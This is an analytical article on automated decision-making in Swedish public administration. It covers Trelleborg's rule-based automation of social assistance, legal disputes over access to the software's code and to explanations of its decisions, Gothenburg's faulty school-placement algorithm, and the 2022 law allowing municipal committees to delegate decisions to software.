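# Automated decision-making in Swedish public administration since Trelleborg

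## How Trelleborg automated social assistance, and how far others followed

Social assistance (*ekonomiskt bistånd*) is means-tested support that Swedish municipalities pay to people who cannot cover their basic living costs. In 2017 Trelleborg, a municipality of about 40,000 people in the far south of the country, began letting software decide some of the monthly applications. The Swedish Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency had already automated some of their case handling in the 2000s, but in municipal social services the law calls for someone to assess each applicant's situation. Trelleborg's automation started a dispute that involved unions, journalists, courts and eventually parliament.

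Social assistance is the last safety net, for people who have exhausted every other way of supporting themselves. In 2018 Sweden's 290 municipalities paid 11.2 billion kronor to 206,000 households, according to *Nuläge för ekonomiskt bistånd* (2020), a survey report from the Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions (SKR). A national standard sets the amount for everyday costs such as food and clothing, and the municipality adds reasonable costs such as rent. The total should give the recipient a reasonable standard of living. This right has been based on chapter 12 of the Social Services Act since July 2025, as Stockholms stad's *Ekonomiskt bistånd 2025* explains. Recipients reapply every month. A municipal committee (*nämnd*) of elected politicians is legally responsible for the benefit and normally delegates the individual decisions to employees.

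The Social Services Act sets goals and leaves much of the rest to professional judgement. Svensson (2019) points out in *Tekniken är den enkla biten* ("The technology is the easy part") that two people with the same income and expenses can therefore lawfully receive different decisions.

### From application to decision

First-time applicants in Trelleborg meet a caseworker in person. Those who later reapply online enter the automated track. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* describes the steps as they stood in early 2020. The applicant enters income and expenses. The software compares the entries with the previous month's, then fetches tax and income statements and student loan records from a database that collects information from seven agencies. It applies fixed rules to approve or reject the application. If the applicant's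 situation has changed significantly since the previous month, the software forwards the application to a caseworker instead of deciding it.

The technique is robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows fixed rules to carry out the steps an official would take in existing computer systems. Trelleborg called its robot Ernst and introduced it as a digital co-worker, but Ernst is only software and does not learn. Socialstyrelsen, the National Board of Health and Welfare, explicitly excludes RPA from its definition of AI. As Svensson explains, RPA suits repetitive, high-volume work with well-structured data, and someone has to specify every step in full detail. Where no rule fits, the program can only hand the case to a person. The online form comes first because without it the software has no structured data to work on.

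An invented example shows how an application can be approved automatically or passed to a caseworker. Suppose the software stops and passes the case on whenever income or rent changes by more than 1,000 kronor from one month to the next, a limit also invented for this example. A single tenant needs 11,000 kronor a month, 5,000 under the standard and 6,000 for rent. In March she earned 3,000 kronor and received 8,000 in social assistance. In April she reports earnings of 3,400 and the same rent. Her figures match the agencies' records and the change of 400 kronor is within the limit, so the software subtracts 3,400 from 11,000, approves 7,600 and starts the payment without an official opening the case. If she had instead moved and reported a rent of 8,000, the change of 2,000 would exceed the limit, and a caseworker would have to find out why she moved and whether the new rent is reasonable.

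Most reapplications in Trelleborg were not automated all the way to decision and payment. *Handling welfare support with RPA*, slides from Trelleborg's Department of Labour, includes a chart for January to August. The share with an automated calculation ranged from 63 to 79 per cent, with a monthly average of about 72 per cent. The share with an automated decision and payment ranged from 26 to 37 per cent, with an average of about 33 per cent. The chart does not give a year or define what it counts. The months are probably from 2018, since the same slides include full-year figures for 2017. The unit is probably the monthly reapplication, because the second average matches AlgorithmWatch's figure for 2020, which was that software handled around one reapplication in three.

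AlgorithmWatch nonetheless describes the system as "fully automated decision-making". That description fits the April application in the example, which no human touched, but not the caseload as a whole, because officials still decided every first application and about two in three reapplications. If both lines of the municipality's chart count the same cases, then in roughly four cases out of ten the software did the arithmetic and a person made the decision, which is decision support rather than automated decision-making.

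### What Trelleborg reported

The municipality mainly wanted to save time so that staff could meet recipients instead of handling documents. Eleonore Schlyter, who spoke for the municipality, told AlgorithmWatch that decisions that could previously take two days now took less than a minute. The number of caseworkers fell from 11 to 3, according to Eticas Foundation's *Trelleborg automated social benefits management*, which takes the figure from an earlier AlgorithmWatch publication. The figure doesn't show how many of the eight lost their jobs and how many moved to other work in the municipality, but Schlyter's account of reallocated staff suggests that at least some moved.

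Trelleborg's slides also compare 2016 with 2017. The number of people who left social assistance for work or studies rose by 22 per cent, from 369 to 450. Payments fell by 11 per cent, from 39.2 million to 34.9 million kronor.

Neither change can be credited to the software, because the robot was one part of a package known as the Trelleborg model, which combined online applications, automated processing, and the transfer of social assistance from the social services to the labour market department. The transfer was aimed directly at the outcomes in question. The slides contrasted a "social perspective", with its focus on the right to support and its long processes, with a "labour market perspective" built on self-sufficiency, "workplace first" and fast efforts. When a municipality starts sending applicants to a workplace immediately, payments would be expected to fall whether or not a robot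 introduced at about the same time contributed anything. The robot also started in 2017, so it can have been running for at most one of the two years compared, while local unemployment and the mix of applicants changed as they always do.

The software may have helped indirectly by freeing the staff who then helped people into work. But hiring more staff would have done that too, and it is impossible to separate the two effects using these figures. Lower payments also don't by themselves show that people were better off, since a municipality spends less when it refuses more applications. The national average payment in 2018 was about 54,000 kronor per household. If each of the 81 extra exits saved a full year's payment at that rate, the total would be roughly 4.4 million kronor, almost exactly the fall in Trelleborg. The actual saving was presumably smaller, because people would have left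 throughout the year. The extra exits could therefore account for a good part of the fall, and something else probably accounts for the rest.

A comparison with similar municipalities that reorganised without a robot, or automated without reorganising, would help, but nobody set up Trelleborg's change that way. The nearest substitute is what other municipalities believed had lowered their costs. In SKR's survey from late 2019, the 50 municipalities with falling costs mostly pointed to their own development work, such as new routines, reorganisation and stricter checks, and 42 per cent named lower unemployment as an important factor. SKR described digitalisation as a strong trend in that development work. Yet digitalisation is the least mentioned factor in SKR's *Från bidrag till jobb*, which collects success factors from municipalities that had reduced social assistance. Some municipalities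 feared that certain forms of digitalisation would work against closer support for the individual.

### The Trelleborg model elsewhere

The state paid to spread the model before anyone had good evidence about its effects. Between 2016 and 2018 Vinnova, the government's innovation agency, funded a project in which SKR and 14 municipalities tried to establish the model elsewhere in the country. According to Svensson, only nine of the municipalities completed the project, and only a couple introduced digital decision-making during it. SKR continued to support automation, and by early 2020 it counted 24 municipalities in a project for that purpose.

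When Kungsbacka, on the west coast, introduced the model in 2018, 12 of 16 social workers left in protest, AlgorithmWatch reported. Some came back, but most left for good. Inger Grahn, a local representative of the union Akademikerförbundet SSR, gave two reasons. The automated part might be illegal, a doubt that many lawyers shared until the law changed in 2022. And moving social assistance to the department for work could keep caseworkers from seeing a family's whole situation, so that they missed problems affecting a child's welfare, for example. Kungsbacka had still not introduced full automation by early 2020. The resignations therefore show how strongly a group of social workers objected to the model, particularly its reorganisation, but not how automated decisions affect a workplace.

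Fewer municipalities had automated social assistance than public discussion suggested. Svensson planned to interview staff in municipalities that had automated, but could not find enough of them and so checked all 290. Eighty-six had an online application for social assistance. Sixteen had a robot in place or about to start, and ten of those had used it for more than six months. Only one municipality let software make the decision, while the others used it to prepare a proposal that a caseworker approved or rejected. SKR's survey, which 93 per cent of municipalities answered at about the same time, similarly found that 22 municipalities, or 8 per cent, had automated all or part of the process, 17 of them with RPA. Another 86 planned to automate. AlgorithmWatch identifies Trelleborg as the only municipality that used automation for decisions.

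Many seem to have followed through, though the newer figures measure something broader. Socialstyrelsen's *E-hälsa och välfärdsteknik i kommunerna 2026* (2026) reports that 46 per cent of the 254 responding municipalities had at least one automated process in social assistance. This was the first fall after several years of growth, which had taken the share from 40 per cent in 2022 to 53 per cent in 2025. Part of the fall may be noise, since the people answering the questionnaire change from year to year and interpret its questions differently. The figure also includes municipalities that have automated only payments. Socialstyrelsen's *E-hälsa och välfärdsteknik i kommunerna 2025* (2025) separated payments from case handling and found that 31 per cent of municipalities had automated some of the case handling.

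Automated decisions remain much rarer. In 2026, 10 per cent of municipalities had an automated decision function somewhere in their social services. Socialstyrelsen calls this unchanged from 2025, although its report for that year gave 8 per cent. The figure also covers decisions on personal safety alarms for older people, which are far simpler than decisions on social assistance, so the share of municipalities that automate social assistance decisions is probably lower. The statistics do not identify individual municipalities or show whether Trelleborg's system still runs as it did in 2020.

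National support for automation has continued. SKR's *Digital basnivå i socialtjänsten* (2024) lists automated social assistance among twelve digital services that every social services department needs. Some large municipalities are moving from proposals towards decisions. Uppsala kommun's *Revidering av arbetsmarknadsnämndens delegations- och arbetsordning 2025* (2025) proposes that the city's labour market committee adjust its rules on who may make decisions, partly because the administration is developing an automated decision function, described as a "robot".

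### Time, judgement and rejected applications

Supporters of automation argue that caseworkers who spend their days on the monthly routine of comparing figures and answering calls about payment dates have little time left to help people, while software works around the clock and applies the same rules to everyone. The caseworkers Svensson interviewed confirmed part of this. Recipients could follow their case on a personal web page and stopped calling to ask whether their papers had arrived. In a few municipalities, staff could handle twice as many cases, and decisions came considerably faster. But much of the relief came from the online service, which staff had used the longest and which a municipality can offer without a robot.

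Evidence on time saved by the automation itself is weaker. Of the 22 automated municipalities in SKR's survey, ten had saved time, nine had seen no gain and three did not know. One respondent had only just started, and another attributed the gain to new ways of working, not to the software. Researchers at Lund University (2023), in a later project that ran from 2020 to 2022, doubted that municipalities had become as efficient as they wanted, because the new technology itself consumed so many resources. In *Blankett till robot*, Lindgren, Toll and colleagues at Linköping University (2023) found everything from successful systems to abandoned projects. They think municipalities underestimate the task by treating it as technical, when most of the effort has to go into mapping and changing how the office works.

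Svensson's 26 interviews in ten municipalities show what takes up some of the time. Staff had to teach developers what social assistance is. The software was exposed to new situations only when people applied, once a month, so improvements were just as slow. Early on, the robot stopped constantly, and each stop made extra work for a caseworker. Errors that don't stop the program are more worrying. When an applicant enters a wrong but plausible figure, the program accepts it and miscalculates the payment. If the invented tenant types 6,500 for her rent instead of 6,000, the change is within the limit and she receives 500 kronor too much. Only a spot check would reveal it. Many caseworkers knew this and kept asking for receipts and bank statements, which protects against errors but takes up the time that automation was supposed to save.

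The social workers' objection is about judgement more than time. Akademikerförbundet SSR, which co-funded Svensson's study because its members were worried, holds that a professional must assess each application individually. Trelleborg answered that this always happens, because every recipient meets a caseworker at the start and a person examines any new circumstances. On this view, no further judgement is needed in a month when a recipient's circumstances have not changed.

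Whether the answer holds depends on which changes the form can register. It records a higher rent, but not that a child has stopped going to school or that a tenant's depression has worsened, which a caseworker who read the application or took the phone call might have noticed. Some of Svensson's interviewees feared that financial problems would hide social ones. But a caseworker who processes hundreds of forms may also miss these changes, and automation could free up time for a proper conversation. Caseworkers said this had happened in the municipalities that had come furthest and had clear goals for the freed time. In others, managers left vacant posts unfilled, and the more qualified social work that was supposed to fill the time stalled. Much of the outcome therefore depends on what managers do with the time saved.

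Svensson adds that over about 25 years, municipalities had made the rules for social assistance so detailed that caseworkers were already doing a kind of manual automation, and some offices had replaced social workers with finance assistants. This made the work easy to hand to RPA. The robot therefore removed little discretion, because caseworkers had little left. But it can entrench their remaining habits. Developers usually built the rules by watching and recording caseworkers, so their assumptions about applicants could pass into a program that looked neutral. Svensson drew these findings from politicians, managers and staff, and had no time to interview recipients.

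*Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) examines outcomes for applicants more directly. It uses 800 cases from four medium-sized municipalities, half from before the introduction of RPA and half from after. To measure generosity, the project plan at Stockholm University provides for comparing what people received with a standardised norm. The use of RPA was not significantly related to the outcome of the assessments. Yet the assessments were far less generous after its introduction than before, especially when people had applied for something outside the national standard. Applying for such extra costs was also a strong predictor of rejection.

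The two findings seem to contradict each other, but both could hold if what people applied for explains the rejections, so that RPA adds no further explanation once the analysis accounts for this, and something else made the municipalities stricter over the same period. That could have been tighter budgets, new guidelines, or a reorganisation like the one that came with the robot in Trelleborg. The software may also have had an indirect effect. If a program handles standard requests smoothly, staff may come to see any other request as an interruption and treat it with more suspicion. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it compares different applicants at two points in time. Doing so would require following municipalities without RPA over the same months. The study also concerns software that supports caseworkers, and Stranz and colleagues conclude that individual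 assessments still need a human being. Its results may not apply to a system like Trelleborg's, which handled about a third of reapplications without human involvement.

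## Who can see the code, and who can prove an error

Comparing case files from before and after automation gives only indirect evidence of what the software does. Reading the software's rules would be more direct, and anyone can ask to see them under the principle of public access (*offentlighetsprincipen*). This principle, which dates from 1766, lets anyone see the official documents of public bodies unless a secrecy rule applies.

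To use this right, a person has to know that the software exists. For *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system*, the media researcher Kaun (2020) asked 321 Swedish public agencies where they made automated decisions. Of the 213 that answered, only 15 reported any. Yet the law thesis *Automatiserat beslutsfattande inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (Myrenius, 2020) puts the number of decisions made without human involvement at hundreds of thousands a day. Both figures can be right, because a few large agencies could account for nearly all the decisions. But Kaun also found no stable understanding of what an algorithm in the welfare system is, so some agencies may not have realised that the question covered their systems.

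### Trelleborg's source code

A public body that receives a request for a document has to decide whether the document is official, which means that the body holds it and has either received it or drawn it up. If it is official, the body has to decide whether a secrecy rule covers the contents. In Sveriges Domstolar's *Case no. 5734-24*, a dispute about the purchase of licence plates, the Swedish Transport Agency used both grounds against the same person. It withheld parts of its notes on the winning bidder's references as secret, and its record of inspecting sample plates because it did not consider that record official. The choice of ground matters because the right of access does not apply to a document that isn't official, so nobody has to consider whether releasing it would do any harm.

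Fredrik (Freddi) Ramel, a journalist at Swedish public radio, tried to obtain the code for Trelleborg's software. After an initial discussion with the municipality, he contacted the Danish company that had written the software, which referred him back to the municipality, the code's owner. He made a formal request in autumn 2019. Trelleborg answered that the code was not an official document, and when he appealed, it argued that the code was a trade secret, as AlgorithmWatch reported. On 21 February 2020, the administrative court of appeal in Gothenburg ordered the municipality to release the code.

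The court gave ownership as a main reason for releasing the code. The company had developed the software for Trelleborg's own needs and no longer had it available as a licensed product. The court also thought release would harm no individual. This made the trade-secret argument weak, since Trelleborg does not compete in the market for welfare software.

Ramel received 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files of XML, a text format for structured data. Some of the files seemed to hold old rules that the software no longer used. The code also worked with other programs, and without its input data, outsiders could not be certain what the rules did. In the earlier example of the tenant, someone reading the files might find the limit of 1,000 kronor without knowing whether the rule was active, or whether another program had already adjusted the income that the rule checked.

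Simon Vinge, chief economist at the union Akademikerförbundet SSR, concluded that having the code changed nothing, which seems too strong. The journalists who analysed it were slowly able to begin outlining a general decision tree, and a municipality that knows outsiders may read its rules has a reason to keep them in order.

They also unexpectedly found the names and personal identity numbers of about 250 people in the files, apparently residents who had been in contact with the municipality about welfare. Some of the sensitive information concerned home care for older people. The details seemed to have been there since 2017, visible to subcontractors as well. When the newspaper Dagens Samhälle asked for the code after the ruling, Trelleborg passed the request to the Danish company, which sent the files without checking them for sensitive information. Trelleborg later reported the leak,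 according to a headline in J++'s *Algorithm investigations* (2020), a list of articles from the data journalists who did the analysis.

The leak complicates the court's view that release would harm nobody. That view was reasonable for the program's rules, but the files also held the kind of information that secrecy rules protect. A municipality can usually black out a name in a letter in seconds, but to find 250 people in 136,000 lines of code, someone has to suspect they are there and search for them.

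### How far the ruling reaches

Many municipalities buy finished software that the supplier still owns. The supplier can then argue that disclosing the code would damage its business. This argument was weaker in Trelleborg's case because the municipality owned the code. A municipality that buys its software may not have the source code, the text that programmers write, because suppliers often deliver only the compiled program, which is machine code that a person can hardly read.

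*HFD 2024 Not 35* (2024), a short ruling from Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen), concerned a request to compile source code. Someone had filed the readable code in a case at the administrative court of appeal in Sundsvall, and a person identified as A.E. asked that court to compile it and show the result on a screen. The court refused because it did not use a compiler, the tool that translates source code into a program a computer can run, and so the compiled programs did not exist in any document it held. A.E. objected that the court could find a free compiler on the internet. The Supreme Administrative Court dismissed the appeal, finding that the lower court had no duty to provide the contents in that way. The Sundsvall court had mentioned printouts of the source code as one possible form of release, but A.E. had asked only for the compiled version.

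The right of access therefore depends on the form in which a public body holds the material. If the same reasoning applies to a municipality that holds only a compiled program, it has no source code to release, and the question of trade secrets does not arise. The Supreme Administrative Court did not rule on that situation, which is probably the more common one.

Secrecy can also block access to software that a public body controls completely. The Social Insurance Agency refused to disclose how its predictive algorithm picked out possible fraud among parents claiming benefit for caring for sick children. Swedish secrecy law protects preparations for an inspection when disclosure would defeat the inspection's purpose. That argument is stronger for a fraud model than for Trelleborg's payment rules, because parents who know what triggers an investigation can avoid triggering one. An applicant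 who learns how the municipality subtracts income from the norm finds out only what the law already allows.

But secrecy of this kind also hides errors and bias. The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained an unpublished dataset on thousands of applicants whom the algorithm had flagged. Their analysis found that the algorithm discriminated against women, migrants, people with low incomes and people without a university education, according to the summary quoted in jmason.ie's *Here we go, with another predictive algorithm-driven bias machine* (2024). The agency had used such systems despite objections from regulatory authorities. The journalists could study the model's results without its code, but they needed records on thousands of people, which a parent under investigation does not have.

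Myrenius considered three ways to get information: public access, a party's right to see the material in their own case, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He concluded that even together they do not always give access to the software. When parliament was about to let municipalities automate more decisions, the ombudsman Lennerbrant (2021) asked the government to take earlier proposals on openness into account, in *Yttrande över betänkandet En väl fungerande ordning för val och beslutsfattande*.

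### An explanation instead of the code

Vinge had taken a different approach from Ramel's, asking Trelleborg in June 2018 how its algorithm made decisions. Staff met him several times and showed him a short film about the automation. He then asked for screenshots of what caseworkers saw. After waiting for most of a year, he complained to JO, the Parliamentary Ombudsmen, in September 2019. JO can investigate and criticise public bodies but cannot change their decisions. The municipality then sent him some screenshots and a flow chart, but he still did not know which factors led to a rejection. Trelleborg considered that it had provided everything he had asked for. By autumn 2020 JO had not answered him.

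The principle of public access was of limited use to Vinge, because it covers existing documents and does not require a municipality to write a good explanation. He instead asked for "meaningful information", a phrase from Article 15 of the GDPR. The article lets people find out whether an organisation is processing their personal data and obtain a copy. If a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects, they are also entitled to meaningful information about its logic, its significance and its likely consequences for them.

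This right belongs to the person whose data the organisation uses. Vinge was asking on behalf of a union, so he could cite the article's standard but probably not enforce it. An applicant for social assistance could enforce it, though she might have to argue that the decision was automated. Trelleborg's project leader said in October 2018 that the municipality had no fully automated decisions, because an official always assessed whether the applicant was available for work. If that is right, the applicant's claim to an explanation is weaker, even in a month when the software calculates and pays the benefit by itself.

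In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified what a proper explanation requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. She asked how the credit agency had reached its result, and the agency invoked trade secrets. The court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

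By this standard, Trelleborg's 136,000 lines of code would not count as an explanation, and a general flow chart probably wouldn't either. The tenant from the earlier example would need to be told something like, "The software subtracted your income of 3,400 kronor from your recognised costs of 11,000 kronor and approved 7,600. If your rent had risen by more than 1,000 kronor, a caseworker would have assessed it." She could check this against her own papers.

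The court ruled that an organisation that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to an independent body, either the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The explanation still covers only one person's case, and some errors do not appear there. In an essay for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), the researcher Charlotta Kronblad, with a particular case in mind, asks how anyone could recognise a wrong decision that depends on another faulty decision five steps down the chain.

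### School places in Gothenburg

In spring 2020 Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, used an algorithm for the first time to allocate school places. Administrators had previously used spreadsheets. Kronblad, who has a background in law and a doctorate in digital transformation, was the parent of one of the children. She describes the case in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), which Vinge and Fjaestad edited and Vinge's union co-published. She is not a neutral witness, but the city's auditors later confirmed much of her account.

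Under the Education Act, children should get the school their parents choose unless this would deprive another child of a place at a school nearby. If a city uses distance to decide priority, case law requires it to use the walking or cycling distance. Gothenburg's system measured in a straight line, even across the wide river that runs through the city.

An invented example shows how such an error spreads. Two children want the last place at a school on the south bank. Ali lives on the same side, 1.8 kilometres away on foot and 1.5 in a straight line. Bea lives across the river, 1.2 kilometres away in a straight line but 6 by way of the bridge. Ali should get the place because his walk is shorter, but the software compares straight-line distances and gives it to Bea. Ali goes to his second choice, where he may take a place that would have gone to a third child, Carl. Carl's parents learn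 only that the school was full. They have never heard of Bea, but the error about her affects Carl's placement even if the software measured his own distance correctly.

Parents saw the results on the city's website at 4 p.m. on 30 April. Kronblad's son and his classmates were spread across eight schools, and four children who lived in the same block each had a place in a different school. About a hundred children from Majorna, a central district, would have to cross the river to Lindholmen by tram, bus and boat.

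Kronblad gives several figures for the damage, each counting something different. The most precise is 450, the number of children the city placed in schools more than eight kilometres away, in breach of its own limit. In early summer the school authority admitted this and offered to correct those placements. "Several hundred" refers to children who spent all their lower secondary years in schools where, in her view, a lawful algorithm would never have put them. She also writes that thousands of children were in the wrong schools, which presumably includes those in Carl's position. That total is hard to verify because someone would have to run the allocation again with walking distances and correct addresses, and even then many different allocations could be lawful.

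In March 2021 the city's auditors strongly criticised the school authority for ignoring warnings from headteachers and the software's developers about the straight-line distances. It had also entered wrong addresses for some schools and given too little weight to parents' choices. Its staff had made only a few spot checks before publication, partly because the authority feared that administrators would be tempted to alter individual decisions. Its own rules required staff to refer any placement that went against the parents' wishes to a supervisor, but they had not done so, and the official who formally made those decisions had never seen them.

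By then Kronblad had already lost in court. In May 2020 she had asked the administrative court in Gothenburg for a legality review, in which a court can strike down a municipal decision but not replace it. She did not appeal her son's placement, because that would have left the fault in the system and helped only a child whose parents knew how to complain. She argued that the whole process was unlawful because software had made the decisions, when municipalities were not then allowed to automate them, and because it had used the wrong distances and neglected parents' choices. As evidence she submitted statistics on where the children had been placed.

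The city replied that the system had only supported officials' decisions and that it had done its best to follow parents' wishes, but it submitted no evidence. The court held that, since the parties disagreed on the facts, Kronblad had to disprove the city's claims and "prove that the placement decisions were made by computer software". Her statistics were not enough. The algorithm might have been, but she had asked for it repeatedly and received neither the code nor a formal refusal. Only ten weeks before the placements appeared, the administrative court of appeal in the same city had ordered Trelleborg to release its code. That ruling did not help Kronblad because, unlike Ramel, she had no refusal to appeal.

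The administrative court of appeal refused Kronblad leave to appeal. The auditors' report came out while she was trying to take the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, and she submitted it. That court also refused leave, without giving reasons. As a result, no court ever examined whether the algorithm was lawful. Refusing leave does not mean that the judges thought the city was right.

Kronblad proposes that in disputes about algorithms the public body should have to prove that its system follows the law, and that courts should be able to review the code as well as individual decisions. Swedish courts already shift the burden of proof in some cases where only one side can obtain the evidence. She also thinks the court could have asked the city for the algorithm under its duty to investigate.

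The most important question was which distance the system used. The city could have answered it by showing one setting or asking the developers who had warned about it, while Kronblad could answer it only by working backwards from hundreds of placements. A public body that cannot show how its software ranks children has a problem even if nobody sues. Complainants normally have to prove their case because otherwise anyone with a suspicion could make a public body defend every decision it takes, but that seems a weak reason to require it here.

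Even with a different burden of proof, parents would have to suspect an algorithm before they could challenge it, and the city had not told them that it used one. A court's review of the code would also be far more useful before the autumn term than after it. If a court had struck down the allocation a year later, the city would have had to move children who had settled into their schools, including many who were happy there.

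In *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI*, published by the Adam Smith Institute, Tim Worstall argues that the algorithm was not to blame, because the council failed to give the software information about the river. He says all organisations make such mistakes, and he sees the real failure as a bureaucracy that will not admit or correct them. He wants to rely less on bureaucracies because he thinks markets correct errors from outside.

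Kronblad mostly agrees with Worstall on the facts. She describes the algorithm as easy to understand and free of AI, and blames the authority for concealing it and the courts for not looking at it. Market competition would not obviously have helped, because somebody has to decide who gets the last place at a popular school. But Worstall also overlooks what automation changed. An administrator assigning children with a spreadsheet would probably have noticed the mistake after sending the first few across the river. The software repeated it for every school in the city, and the authority published the results without checking them.

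## When Swedish law lets a machine decide

Kronblad's argument that Gothenburg had no right to let software place children in schools relied on a mismatch between two laws. Since July 2018 the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how public bodies handle cases, has recognised automated decisions, which a machine makes without any official taking an active part in the case. The Act covers municipalities as well as state agencies. In a municipality, however, the power to decide belongs to a committee of politicians, and the Local Government Act listed everyone to whom the committee could delegate it: its chair and deputy chairs acting together, a subcommittee, a member, a substitute or an employee. Because the list did not include software, a municipality could automate every step before the decision, but a person had to make the decision itself.

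State agencies faced no such obstacle. About 97 per cent of the Transport Agency's decisions on individuals in 2019 were automated, according to SOU's *En väl fungerande ordning för val och beslutsfattande i kommuner och regioner* (2021), a government inquiry led by the retired judge Marianne Eliason. In 2018 the Tax Agency's systems settled the property assessments of 2.27 million out of 2.41 million small houses. Eric Leijonram of the privacy authority IMY has noticed in meetings with his European counterparts that many countries are far more sceptical of automated decisions. He thinks Sweden had good reasons to be less sceptical, because these decisions followed fixed rules and made the administration efficient, lawful and objective.

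### Trelleborg's defence

Trelleborg argued that an official remained responsible. The project leader made the strongest form of this argument, saying that an official always assessed whether the applicant was available for work. If someone did this each month before the software issued the payment, the system was decision support and Trelleborg needed no new law. But the municipality's own chart shows about a third of reapplications going through to decision and payment automatically. The caseworker may have checked availability at some other point, in which case a person worked on the case but hardly took part in the decision. Responsibility alone is not enough, since a manager can be responsible for thousands of payments without having looked at any of them.

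SKR had spent years helping municipalities copy the Trelleborg model, but it did not think the law allowed the model's most distinctive part, automated decisions. In 2019 it wrote to the government that the existing rules kept municipalities from making full use of the technology. *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och ny lag om proportionella val i kommuner och regioner* (Dalman, 2022), a circular by SKR's lawyer to municipalities and regions, stated that they had until then lacked legal support for automated decisions. The union had raised the same doubt in Kungsbacka. *Maskinerna är våra vänner, utan dem inget paradis* (Elmgren, 2020), a student thesis at Lund University, also described Trelleborg as having automated without a legal framework.

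### What changed in July 2022

*Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (Svensk författningssamling, 2022) added "an automated decision function" to the list in chapter 6, section 37, of the Local Government Act. Since 1 July 2022, a committee has been able to delegate a particular case, or a group of cases, to software. The committee remains responsible. It must establish that the law permits automation of that type of case before delegating, and monitor the system afterwards. It also needs staff who can take over cases the software cannot process and correct wrong decisions.

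The government argued for the change in *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (Regeringen, 2022) on the grounds that municipalities needed to reduce administration and that the state agencies' experience had been mostly good. That is fair as far as speed goes, but it is less clear whether the agencies' decisions were right. The National Audit Office had examined parental benefit, income tax and driving licence permits in 2020. According to the inquiry's summary of its findings, efficiency had risen and legal certainty had improved in some respects, but the agencies did too little to check whether automated decisions were correct. They also handled cases with a high risk of fraud and error poorly, and lacked clear, readable documentation of the automated process.

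Section 38 already barred committees from delegating some decisions to anyone, such as decisions on the goals of their work and decisions of major importance to an individual. The amendment added four groups of cases that a committee can still delegate to a person but not to software.

Cases open only to legality review are the most important group. The Administrative Procedure Act's rules on access to the file, hearing the party, correction and appeal do not apply to them, and the government regarded those rules as the safeguards that EU law demands. Only members of the municipality can ask for a legality review, so an outsider treated wrongly by the software might have no remedy. The inquiry considered applying the Act's rules whenever software made the decision, but rejected this because people with the same kind of case would then have different procedural rights.

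The second group is decisions that nobody can appeal, such as those on residents' parking. A recital in the GDPR suggests that people should be able to challenge an automated decision. The EU Court of Justice had not said whether this always requires a right of appeal, so the government took a cautious approach.

Procurement decisions may not be automated because the procurement laws exclude the rules on access to the file and hearing the party. Suppliers can go to court under separate rules, but the inquiry did not have time to analyse whether this offered enough protection, and it saw little scope for automating such decisions anyway. The government also excluded systems in which users choose their provider, for example of home care, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to most of them. The Act does apply to the corresponding system for electronic identification, but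 the government excluded that too, to keep the rule uniform.

### School travel and personal alarms

These exclusions can treat similar decisions differently, as school transport shows. Under the Education Act, pupils have a right to free transport if they need it because of distance, traffic, a disability or some other special circumstance, and they can bring an administrative appeal if the municipality refuses. If pupils have chosen a school other than the one the municipality would have given them, it only has to transport them if it can do so without organisational or financial difficulties, and that decision is open only to legality review.

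Three invented pupils live in a municipality that provides school transport to those who live more than 3 kilometres from their assigned school. Elsa lives 3.4 kilometres from hers, so software can approve her application. Omar lives 2.6 kilometres from his, along a fast road with no pavement. He may still have a right to transport because of the traffic, so someone needs to look at the road. Vera has chosen a school 5 kilometres away. Section 38 bars software from deciding her application, which depends on whether the bus has room and what a detour would cost.

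Less than three weeks after the amendment took effect, Sundsvalls kommun (2022), a municipality in northern Sweden, announced that software would now decide applications for school travel. The software already checked the distance between home and school, but an official had still decided each case by hand. The municipality published the source code and details of the process, so nobody has to go to court for the code, as Ramel did in Trelleborg.

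The reform probably saved less time than it might seem. Before it, the robot prepared a record and an official decided, and Sundsvalls kommun (2021) reported that an application could take a day, down from at least a week with paper forms and post. Removing the official could save only part of that day, plus the official's own time.

There is also some confusion about which decisions suit automation. The government gave residence and distance as examples of fixed conditions to consider when judging whether a type of case is suitable, and the inquiry thought such conditions the most obvious candidates. Dalman cites the same examples as reasons against automation, which looks like a misreading of the bill. A municipality that strictly followed the circular would have to leave Elsa's application to an official.

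Sundsvalls kommun's *Checklista för bedömning av automatiserat beslutsfattande* takes almost the opposite position. It says that purely mechanical decisions, which leave no room for independent judgement, need no delegation, and one of its examples is a benefit that depends on the distance between home and school. If so, Sundsvall could have automated Elsa's approval before 2022. The exclusions in section 38 wouldn't apply to such a decision either, because they only limit delegation, but the GDPR still would. Although approving Elsa is mechanical, refusing Omar is not, because a refusal based on distance alone would ignore the other grounds in the Education Act.

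Personal safety alarms for older people are another likely candidate for automation. The applicant asks for a standard device, and a municipality that grants one to everyone over a certain age has little to investigate. Göteborgs Stad refers its staff to a guide on both automated and manual handling of alarms, so it has kept a manual process. "Handling" can mean anything from registering an application to deciding it, so the guide does not prove that software makes the decision.

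### Are the safeguards enough?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection authorities cite the granting or refusal of a statutory social benefit as an example. One exception applies when national law permits the decision and provides suitable safeguards for the person's rights and interests.

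The government's bill argued first that Article 22 might cover only decisions that involve profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health or reliability. A robot that subtracts income from a norm arguably doesn't do this. The government admitted that this reading was uncertain and relied on a second argument, that the Administrative Procedure Act already contains the safeguards. Under the act, a party can see the file, comment on material before the decision, have errors corrected and appeal to a court. State agencies had worked under the same rules since 2018, and parliament had not objected.

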